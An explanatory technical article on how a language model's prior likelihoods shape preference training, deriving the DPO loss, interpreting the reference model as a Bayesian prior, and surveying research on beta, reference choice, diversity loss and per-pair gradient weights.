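# How a language model's prior likelihoods shape its learning from preference data

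## Preference pairs, likelihoods and the reference model

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take a prompt and two responses, mark one as better, and adjust the model's parameters so that the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. They use preference training mainly for qualities that are hard to state as rules, such as helpfulness and tone.

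By the time a model is trained on preference pairs, earlier training has made some responses to a prompt thousands of times more probable than others. These prior likelihoods are part of the formula used to train the model on each pair.

### The likelihood of a response

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens written so far. The likelihood of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With x for the prompt, y for a response of T tokens and π for the model (researchers call it a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning), the rule is:

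π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)

Multiplying many probabilities can give a number too small for a computer to represent accurately, so researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is zero if the model is certain to give that response and negative otherwise.

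Each additional token adds a term that is zero or negative, so log-likelihood falls as a response gets longer. A response of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log-likelihood of about −4.5 (using natural logarithms, as everywhere below), or a likelihood of about 1%. A response of 200 equally predictable tokens has a log-likelihood of about −44.6, or a likelihood of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, though it may be just as good. Comparing raw log-likelihoods mostly compares lengths, so some training methods divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens.

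A small example avoids the problem of length and makes the later arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that a prompt has only four possible answers, each one token long, and that the model begins with these probabilities:

| Answer | Prior probability | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| B | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| C | 0.09 | −2.41 |
| D | 0.01 | −4.61 |

The table leaves open which answer is best. That information has to come from outside the model.

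### From demonstrations to comparisons

Two stages usually come before preference training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show it prompts with good responses and raise the likelihood of those responses, token by token. SFT teaches the model to follow instructions and answer in the expected form, but someone has to supply the good responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and that for properties such as politeness or creativity there may be no single correct response.

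A preference pair records one such comparison as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. The chosen response, from GPT-4, is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change. The rejected response, from Flan-T5-XXL, is "Jacob Zuma". The label gives only the order of the two responses, not how much better the chosen one is or whether either is good.

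To get from orderings to a quantity that a model can maximize, researchers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

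Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal reward are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these predictions, so the absolute level of reward cannot be determined from preference pairs, however many there are. The derivation below depends on this fact.

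### Reward minus divergence from the reference

Developers have only an estimate of the reward, and it is reliable only for responses like those that people compared. A model trained to maximize this estimate without any other constraint can learn to produce responses for which the estimate is wrong, or to give the same high-scoring answer every time.

Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. This copy is the reference model, π_ref, and it is usually the SFT model. The objective then charges the trained model for departing from it. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the responses that the trained model now gives:

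KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all responses y

The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and how fast it grows depends on where training moves the probability. Suppose training moves 0.20 from A to B in the four-answer example, so that A has 0.50 and B has 0.40. The divergence is then 0.50 × log(0.50/0.70) + 0.40 × log(0.40/0.20), or about 0.11. Moving the same 0.20 from A to D would give a divergence of about 0.47, more than four times as much, because the reference model gave D so little probability.

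The full objective is to maximize, on average over prompts,

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the reference model. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further away to gain reward. The objective can also be read as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior.

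Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of pursuing this objective, has two steps. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs, commonly by taking a language model and replacing its output layer with one that returns a single number. They choose its parameters to maximize the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the recorded preferences. Then they run reinforcement learning, in which the language model samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable, subject to the KL penalty. The procedure works, but it requires sampling throughout training and keeping several models in memory at once. PPO also needs a "critic" model that estimates expected reward, although Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*,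 list newer algorithms that do without it.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that, for any fixed reward, the objective has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model, π_r, multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* works through the proof. Divided by β, the objective for one prompt equals log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_r), where π is the model under training. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence cannot be negative, so the objective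 is highest when π equals π_r.

The formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) runs over every text the model could write and is expensive even to estimate. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward, however, gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The probability of the recorded preference becomes

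P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(β log [π_r(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_r(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

The last step puts the model under training, π, in the place of π_r and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That means minimizing the negative logarithm of the expression above, averaged over all pairs:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

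The implicit reward of a response is β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is positive if the response has gained probability since training began and negative if it has lost some. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the DPO loss falls as this margin rises. The gradient of the loss pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down.

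A rearrangement shows where the prior likelihoods come in:

reward margin = β × ([log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)] − [log π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

The second bracket is the reference margin, the reference model's log-likelihood of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. It is fixed for each pair, and developers can compute it before training. It is negative when the model began with a higher likelihood for the rejected response.

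Suppose a labeller prefers B to A in the four-answer example. The reference margin is −1.61 − (−0.36), or −1.25. If the labeller had preferred D to A, the margin would be −4.25. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for either pair. Suppose training on the first pair, with β at 0.1, then changes the model's probabilities to 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. The implicit reward is now 0.069 for B and −0.034 for A, so the reward margin is 0.103 and the loss is 0.64. The loss can fall while the model still gives A more probability than B, because it measures change from the reference model, not the final ranking.

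DPO turns preference training into an ordinary classification problem. Each pair requires four log-likelihoods, two from the trained model and two from the reference model, and no sampling. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue, and better at controlling the sentiment of generated text. RLHF applies the KL penalty to responses the model generates during training, whereas standard DPO compares the trained model with the reference only on the responses in a fixed dataset. The two methods share an objective and are exactly equivalent in theory, but with limited data they can produce different models.

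### Where developers use preference pairs now

According to Lambert, Zephyr-β made DPO popular in October 2023, and later models such as Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B also used it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has since replaced some preference tuning. In RLVR, a program checks each response, for example by running code against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, reports that teams training models for checkable reasoning and agent tasks often skip preference tuning entirely. The developers of Mellum 2 used only checkable prompts in their reinforcement learning because the noise of a learned reward model could have dominated the training signal, according to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

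Other recent models still depend on pairs, though the evidence here comes from models with publicly available parameters, and practice at companies that keep theirs private may differ. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using DPO between SFT and RLVR to strengthen reasoning as well as to match human preferences. The developers built pairs with a wide gap in quality, on the theory that the gap teaches more than the absolute quality of either response. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 such pairs, in which the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model's response was treated as the better one without a person comparing the two.

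Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) uses an online form of DPO, in which the model being trained samples two responses to each prompt to form a preference pair. A reward model estimates the probability that each response is the better one, and the loss uses those probabilities instead of a hard label. In the reasoning versions of the model, this stage comes last, after reinforcement learning, and is meant to improve conversation.

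Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss public institutions, follows a similar order. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they applied online DPO to the 8-billion-parameter version after RLVR. The 70-billion version gave short and brittle responses under online DPO alone, so they first trained it on a fixed set of pairs. They collected responses from 24 models, had another model score them, and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest. Preference training raised the average on their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. It helped even on tasks where programs can check the result. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions such as formatting requirements, the 8-billion model's score rose from 85.8 after RLVR to 89.6 after online DPO.

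The settings in that report also show why a value of β means little unless you know the form of the loss. Xu and colleagues used 0.1 for online DPO and 25 for training on the fixed set, but the loss for the fixed set divides each log-likelihood by the response's length. For a 250-token response, dividing 25 by 250 gives 0.1, the same value as for online DPO.

NVIDIA has kept the older two-step method in its recent models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving a score, partly on human comparisons. It cited evidence that such models generalize better than Bradley–Terry reward models and are harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which such a model compares every pair of responses sampled for a prompt. By October 2026, NVIDIA was using preference data less directly. In the recipe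 of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it used newly collected preference data in training a specialized "alignment teacher" with RLHF, then trained the Super model to match the token probabilities of this teacher and several others. The smaller Lightning model received only SFT and RLVR.

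## The reference model as a Bayesian prior

Bayes' rule revises probabilities in light of evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by a factor for how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. The best solution to the KL-regularized objective has the same form. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β) and divides by a constant. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the reference model actually is a prior over responses, that the reward is evidence, and that training is an attempt to compute the posterior.

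### From reward to evidence

Their argument starts with a model trained to maximize expected reward with no penalty. The best solution puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward. A more accurate reward model or a more thorough search would not prevent this, because any probability on a lower-reward response reduces the expected reward. Korbak and colleagues assume that developers instead want a model that still produces a range of fluent texts, and whose probabilities still carry information about its uncertainty. The goal of training is then a whole distribution over responses.

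The next premise makes the reference model the prior. Before any preference data arrives, π_ref(y) is the probability of each response.

The reward then has to become evidence. Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable O, which equals 1 when a response meets the developers' standard, and they assume that

P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y))

If r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, for example, then O = 1 means that the text is inoffensive. A probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm, the reward, cannot exceed zero. This restriction is minor because developers can subtract the same amount from every reward without changing any predicted preference.

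Bayes' rule now gives the distribution of responses, given that they meet the standard:

P(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)) / Z

This is the best policy under the KL-regularized objective with β at 1. For any other β, r(y)/β takes the place of r(y).

The proof given with the DPO derivation shows that increasing the objective is equivalent to moving the model closer to this posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means finding the distribution closest to a posterior among those that a given kind of model can represent.

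*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short alternative proof of the result. At the optimum, r(y) − β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] has the same value for every response, so moving a little probability from one response to another does not improve the objective.

The Bayesian reading is easiest to follow when the preference is absolute. Suppose that answer A in the four-answer example is forbidden and the others are equally acceptable. Conditioning on "not A" gives B a probability of 0.67, C 0.30 and D 0.03, which leaves the odds among the three unchanged. Developers could train a model towards these probabilities, or they could sample from the unchanged reference model and discard every A. Korbak and colleagues say the main benefit of their view is that it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A model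 can go wrong because the target distribution misrepresents what people want or because training fails to reach it.

The argument depends heavily on its assumption about exp(r(y)), which is a convention. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% preference for B over A means that exp(r(y)) is three times as large for B as for A. The argument then treats B as three times as likely to meet the standard. But three quarters of raters might prefer B even when both answers meet the standard, or when neither does.

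Korbak and colleagues also suggested that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They pointed out that reward maximization degenerates without a divergence term, while some methods that minimize a divergence but are not reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. They acknowledged that their account did not explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, and that it gave little help with choosing settings such as β. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) also applied conditioning to pretraining, and found that using human feedback from the start tended to work better than adding it only in fine-tuning.

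### Posterior odds

The constant Z disappears when one compares two responses. The Bradley–Terry model also makes exp(r(B) − r(A)) equal to the raters' odds, meaning the share who prefer B divided by the share who prefer A. So

final odds of B to A = prior odds of B to A × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved an equivalent formula for RLHF and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. In the four-answer example, B starts with a probability of 0.20 and A with 0.70, so the prior odds of B to A are 0.29. If 75% of raters prefer B, the raters' odds are 3.

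| β | Factor from the raters, 3^(1/β) | Final odds of B to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | about 16,900 |

Three quarters of raters prefer B and a quarter prefer A, but with β at 1 the trained model still gives A a higher probability than B. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces A's probability to almost zero.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the strength of the evidence depends on the evidence itself, but here developers set it by choosing β, which raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. If raters favor B by 3 to 1, raising those odds to the tenth power has the same effect as ten independent observations that each favor B by 3 to 1. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which corresponds to powers from 100 down to 10. At β = 0.1, two responses that start out equally likely and split raters 80 to 20 end up with probabilities of 99.9999%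 and 0.0001%.

Taking logarithms shows how much prior disadvantage a preference can overcome:

final log-odds = reference margin + (reward gap / β)

D starts 4.25 below A in log-likelihood. For D to become as likely as A, 98.6% of raters must prefer it at β = 1, but only 60% at β = 0.1. The prior still matters at the usual settings, because differences in log-likelihood between long responses are much larger. The 200-token response described earlier has a log-likelihood about 40 below that of the 20-token one, so even at β = 0.1, 98% of raters must prefer it for the two to become equally likely.

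A single β also does two jobs. The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities, the cross-entropy (how improbable the trained model's responses are under the reference model) and the entropy (how spread out the trained model's own probabilities are). Slocum and colleagues gave each its own coefficient, keeping β for the cross-entropy and using α for the entropy. The odds formula becomes

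final odds = (prior odds)^(β/α) × (raters' odds)^(1/α)

With β at 0.1 and α at 1, the final odds of B to A are about 2.65, close to the raters' odds of 3 to 1. In their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, values of α between those for standard DPO and full proportionality worked best. They suspected label noise was the reason. Raters in their dataset disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and if much of that disagreement is error, exaggerating the majority view works like taking a majority vote.

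### Three meanings of "prior"

So far, "prior" has meant a distribution over responses. Two other things are also called priors, and confusing the three makes preference training look more Bayesian than it is.

DPO has no prior belief about rewards. A statistician might have one, considering small reward gaps more plausible than huge ones before seeing any comparisons, and would then need many labels to accept a huge gap. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) explains that DPO's loss comes from maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the rewards that make the recorded preferences most probable. If 3 of 4 raters prefer B, the estimated odds for B are 3 to 1, the same as if 300 of 400 do. If all 4 prefer B, the estimated reward gap is infinite, and the posterior gives A no probability, whatever the reference model gave it. A mild prior on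 rewards, equivalent to one imaginary vote for each side, would change the odds to 5 to 1 for 4 of 4 and 2 to 1 for 3 of 4, while barely moving the estimate from 400 raters. Two later losses, MaPPO and PIPA, bring prior information into the estimate.

DPO thus uses a prior over responses but not over the rewards it estimates. In practice, a model rarely reaches an infinite reward gap, because all pairs share the same parameters and training stops after a limited number of steps. Both limits come from the training procedure, not the posterior formula.

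The prior is distinct from the starting point of training, which is the set of parameter values before the first update. Developers usually start from the reference model, so the two coincide, but the mathematics doesn't require this. The exact posterior does not depend on where training began, but a model after a few thousand updates does. Stopping early therefore also keeps the model near its starting point, with or without a KL penalty.

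Developers can also change the reference partway through training. *ARMOR* (2026) describes one experiment in which the best model so far replaced the reference when training continued. Using one posterior as the next prior is ordinary Bayesian practice if each update uses new evidence. If the same reward model is used again, the same evidence counts twice. In the exact solution, two rounds at β = 0.1 with the same rewards give the same result as one round at β = 0.05.

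### Whether training reaches the posterior

The posterior keeps some probability on every response the reference model could produce, as long as the response's reward is finite. Trained models often lose far more variety than this formula implies. *ARMOR* traces part of the problem to the direction of the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for writing responses that are improbable under the reference model but penalizes it little for dropping probable ones. In the four-answer example, a model that always answers A has a divergence of only 0.36, compared with 4.61 for a model that always answers D. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always answering A is 0.036, so a tiny error in the rewards could be enough to favor total collapse.

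*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested KL-regularized training on bigram models, in which the probability of each token depends only on the one before. These models are small enough to compute how far training ended from its target. From each of eight random starting models, training made nearly all outputs valid, but variety fell towards zero and the distance from the target grew. Bigram models much closer to the target existed, although one of them produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. When a model can't represent the target, training can match only part of it, and here it increased validity at the expense of variety. Large language models can represent far more than bigram models, so the effect may not be the same size in them.

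Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the expected-reward part of the objective and argues that the KL term only counteracts it, so developers have to tune β carefully to prevent collapse. The second explanation fits the mathematics better, since removing the KL term makes collapse complete. Slocum and colleagues did establish that one coefficient cannot separately control the reference model's influence and the variety of the responses.

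In instruction-tuned models, the concentration can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts required a uniform choice among options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the gap in log-odds exceeded 14, which corresponds to odds of more than a million to one. Preference training with β = 0.1 would produce almost that gap from an 80–20 split among raters, but this does not prove that preference training caused the observed gap.

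### When the evidence repeats the prior

Bayes' rule also assumes that the evidence adds something to the prior. Preference labels may partly repeat it, if raters favor text that already has a high probability under the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, called this tendency typicality bias. They based the hypothesis on psychological findings that people like what is familiar and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They wrote the reward that raters' choices reveal as

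r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here r_true is the real usefulness of a response, and α (a different quantity from the entropy coefficient above) is the strength of the bias. The last term cancels, as in the DPO derivation. Putting this reward into the posterior gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The prior now affects the result twice, once through the reference model and once through the raters. Suppose the four answers are equally good, so r_true is the same for all of them. Unbiased raters would leave the probabilities unchanged. With these raters, if α equals β, then γ is 2 and A rises from 70% to 91%, even though nothing has shown it to be better than the others. For the same reason, the model comes to favor the most conventional of many equally good jokes.

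To measure α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. They checked whether raters found the more probable response in each pair more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using the probabilities of Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those of GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. A difference of one standard deviation in log-likelihood raised the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, their estimates of α were lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

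The researchers fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, but the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response, so the fitted values can go straight into the formula only for one-token answers. For those, an α of 0.57 with β at 0.1 gives a γ of 6.7, enough to raise A from 70% to 99.98%. For two 200-token responses, the equivalent α is 0.57/200, and γ is only about 1.03. The experiment gives good evidence that the bias exists, but much weaker evidence that it explains severe collapse in long texts. Responses matched on correctness can also differ in other ways, such as clarity, which could make a response both more probable and more helpful.

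In a second test, *Verbalized Sampling* compared the probabilities from five base models, which had no preference training, with the labels in four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. Part of that agreement may reflect real quality, since a model trained on a lot of good writing should favor good responses to some extent. The labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 instead of people.

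The loss of variety is clear in a 70-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family, which the researchers followed through its training stages. A measure of how much its responses differ in meaning fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO, with some of the drop occurring during SFT. SFT doesn't have to reduce variety, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be either too uniform or too varied compared with the target data, and that SFT can correct both problems. Preference data is harder to fix by collecting more of it. If raters favor typical text, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same bias.

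Much of the prior seems to survive preference training and to be recoverable with a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with the probability of each, and sampled from that list. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for a single response. On the Tülu model after DPO, it brought the diversity measure back to about 15%. They also asked GPT-4.1 to name a US state and compared its answers with how often each state appears in a large web corpus. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.54 with the plain question and 0.14 when the model listed its answers with probabilities.

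### Varying β and the reference model

If the reference model works as a prior, changing its weight or quality should change the result predictably. In the standard early test, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) applied DPO to two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one based on Mistral and one from Tülu 2, using about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares each model's responses with its own and the score is corrected for length. They also measured ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one.

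| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tülu 2: score | Tülu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Ranking accuracy rose steadily as β fell, as expected when the prior loses weight, but quality peaked at a β of 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other, below the then common 0.1. At slightly lower values, the Tülu model stopped producing usable text. Liu and colleagues found that low values of β coincided with extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, which helps to explain why outputs grew longer. Limiting the divergence of whole responses evidently still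 allows drastic changes to single tokens.

They also tried two other priors on the Mistral model. The first was a uniform prior over all possible texts, which amounts to dropping the reference model from the loss. The second was the probability of the response without its prompt. With the best β for each, the uniform prior scored 12.84, the prior without the prompt 13.63, and the ordinary reference model 16.25. Knowing which responses are plausible for a given prompt therefore helped, at least on this benchmark. The uniform prior also led to responses about twice as long as those from ordinary DPO.

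A better prior should help more and deserve more weight. Liu and colleagues tested this by training the same two models against stronger references. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the Mistral model scored 20.25, just below the reference's own 20.55, and the best β rose to 1.0. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored much higher, at 34.40, but with it as the reference the Mistral model scored only 15.37, compared with 16.25 when the reference was its own SFT version. The opposite happened with the Tülu model, which descends from Llama 2. The Llama reference raised its best score slightly, to 11.17, again at β = 1.0, while the Mistral reference left it below its score before DPO. The researchers suggested that a reference has to resemble the model being trained, though two models and two references are too few to show what kind of resemblance matters.

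Bayes' rule does not require the reference model to match the starting model, but the training procedure gives a reason to match them. When they differ, the implicit rewards are not all zero at the start of training. Training may then produce changes that compensate for differences between the two models and have little to do with the raters' preferences.

In the posterior formula, a smaller β always allows a larger departure from the reference. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, showed that this does not hold in training at a fixed learning rate. β also multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, so a smaller β makes the updates smaller. When Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 with plain gradient descent, the KL divergence per token rose from 0.54 at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002. At still smaller values the model hardly left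 its starting point, even though the formula puts the posterior furthest from the reference there.

A simple model of training, in which updates on a pair stop mattering once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ, accounts for the pattern. The gradient with respect to the log-likelihood margin starts at β/2, so if β is less than 2τ, even the first updates are too small to matter. The largest departure occurs when β is about 4.6τ, or 0.0028 in these experiments. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose smallest β was 0.005, though their models and training setup were different. AdamW, the optimizer that most developers use, partly hides the effect because it adjusts the size of each update, but Kruzhilov also found the effect with AdamW at very small β.

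The DPO loss doesn't reliably show how far a model has moved from the reference model, because it depends on β and the log-likelihood margin only through their product. A small β with a large margin can give the same loss as a large β with a small margin. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence from the reference model differed several-fold. Developers therefore have to measure the divergence directly to learn how much of the prior remains.

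## How strongly one pair changes the model

At each training step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. How much a model learns from one preference pair depends on that pair's contribution to the gradient. In DPO, this contribution is a direction multiplied by a number called the update weight.

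### The DPO gradient

Write m for the reward margin of a pair. The DPO loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin is

m = β × ([log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)] − reference margin)

The reference margin is a constant, so it has no gradient. The chain rule then gives

gradient of the loss = −βσ(−m) × [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the bracket is the direction of the update. The update weight is βσ(−m), which lies between 0 and β. It approaches β when the margin is very negative and falls towards zero as the margin grows. The reference model appears only in the weight, while the direction comes entirely from the model under training.

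Rafailov and colleagues describe a pair's weight as higher when the implicit reward puts the two responses in the wrong order. The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so if training starts from that model, every reward margin is zero at first and every pair gets the same weight, β × σ(0) = β/2. DPO therefore does not begin by concentrating on pairs that the model ranked wrongly before training, although it is commonly misread that way.

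In the four-answer example, with β at 0.1, the pairs "B over A" and "A over B" both start with a weight of 0.05, even though the first contradicts the model's initial ranking and the second agrees with it. "D over A" also starts at 0.05, although the model gave D a probability of only 0.01. Two recent analyses that approximate DPO by a linear model around its starting point make this equal start explicit. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that all the initial margins are zero, and Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, derive the factor β/2 for the first update.

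The equality is exact only for the first batch of pairs. After that, changes to the parameters may also have shifted the margins of pairs not yet used in training. The equality also fails if the reference is a different model from the starting model, as in some of the experiments by Liu, Liu and Cohan. Suppose the two models' log-likelihood gaps for a pair differ by 20. With β at 0.1, the initial margin is then 2 or −2, and the initial weight is 0.012 or 0.088, respectively.

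### How the weights diverge

A pair's weight depends on how much the log-likelihood gap between its chosen and rejected responses has grown since training began. The table gives the weight for three values of β.

| Growth in the gap | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0052 | 0.073 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.0048 | 0.027 | 0.0033 |
| 50 | 0.0038 | 0.0007 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |

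For two responses of 200 tokens each, a growth of 10 requires an average change of only 0.025 per token, up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one.

Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.5 for summarization. At that value, pairs start with five times the weight they have at their default of 0.1. They also lose it much sooner, and a growth of 10 removes almost 99% of it. With β at 0.01, the weights stay close to equal for a long time, so pairs the model has already learned keep changing it almost as strongly as pairs it has not learned.

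β appears twice in the weight, once as a multiplier and once inside σ, so its effect depends on the size of the margin as well as its sign. When the margin is negative, a larger β gives a stronger update, which helps the model catch up with the reference, as Ren and Sutherland (2025) write in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. When the margin is positive, raising β increases the weight until the reward margin reaches about 1.28, and reduces it beyond that point. Ren and Sutherland's statement that a larger β makes the model update less when the margin is positive therefore holds only above that value.

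Optimizers that rescale each update, such as AdamW, largely cancel the factor β/2 at the start because all pairs share it, but they keep the differences in weight between pairs.

Sasaki and Sato measured how much the weights of preference pairs differ. They trained two instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback pairs, added up each pair's weight over training, and calculated the share of the total that went to the most heavily weighted 10% of 1,000 pairs. If all pairs had equal weight, that share would be 10%.

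| Model | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 11.2% | 39.9% | 43.8% |

The pairs had nearly equal influence during the first pass through the data. By the end of the third pass, a tenth of them accounted for about half of the total influence. In two small GPT-2 models trained on a different dataset, that share took 1,000 passes to reach 40% to 44%.

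Sasaki and Sato's theory explains the trend. If the linear approximation holds and some update can satisfy every label, long training moves the parameters in the direction that maximizes the smallest margin. A few "support" pairs determine that direction, much as a few borderline examples determine the boundary in a support vector machine. They acknowledge that large models may not stay close to the linear approximation throughout DPO, but the measurements come from ordinary full training.

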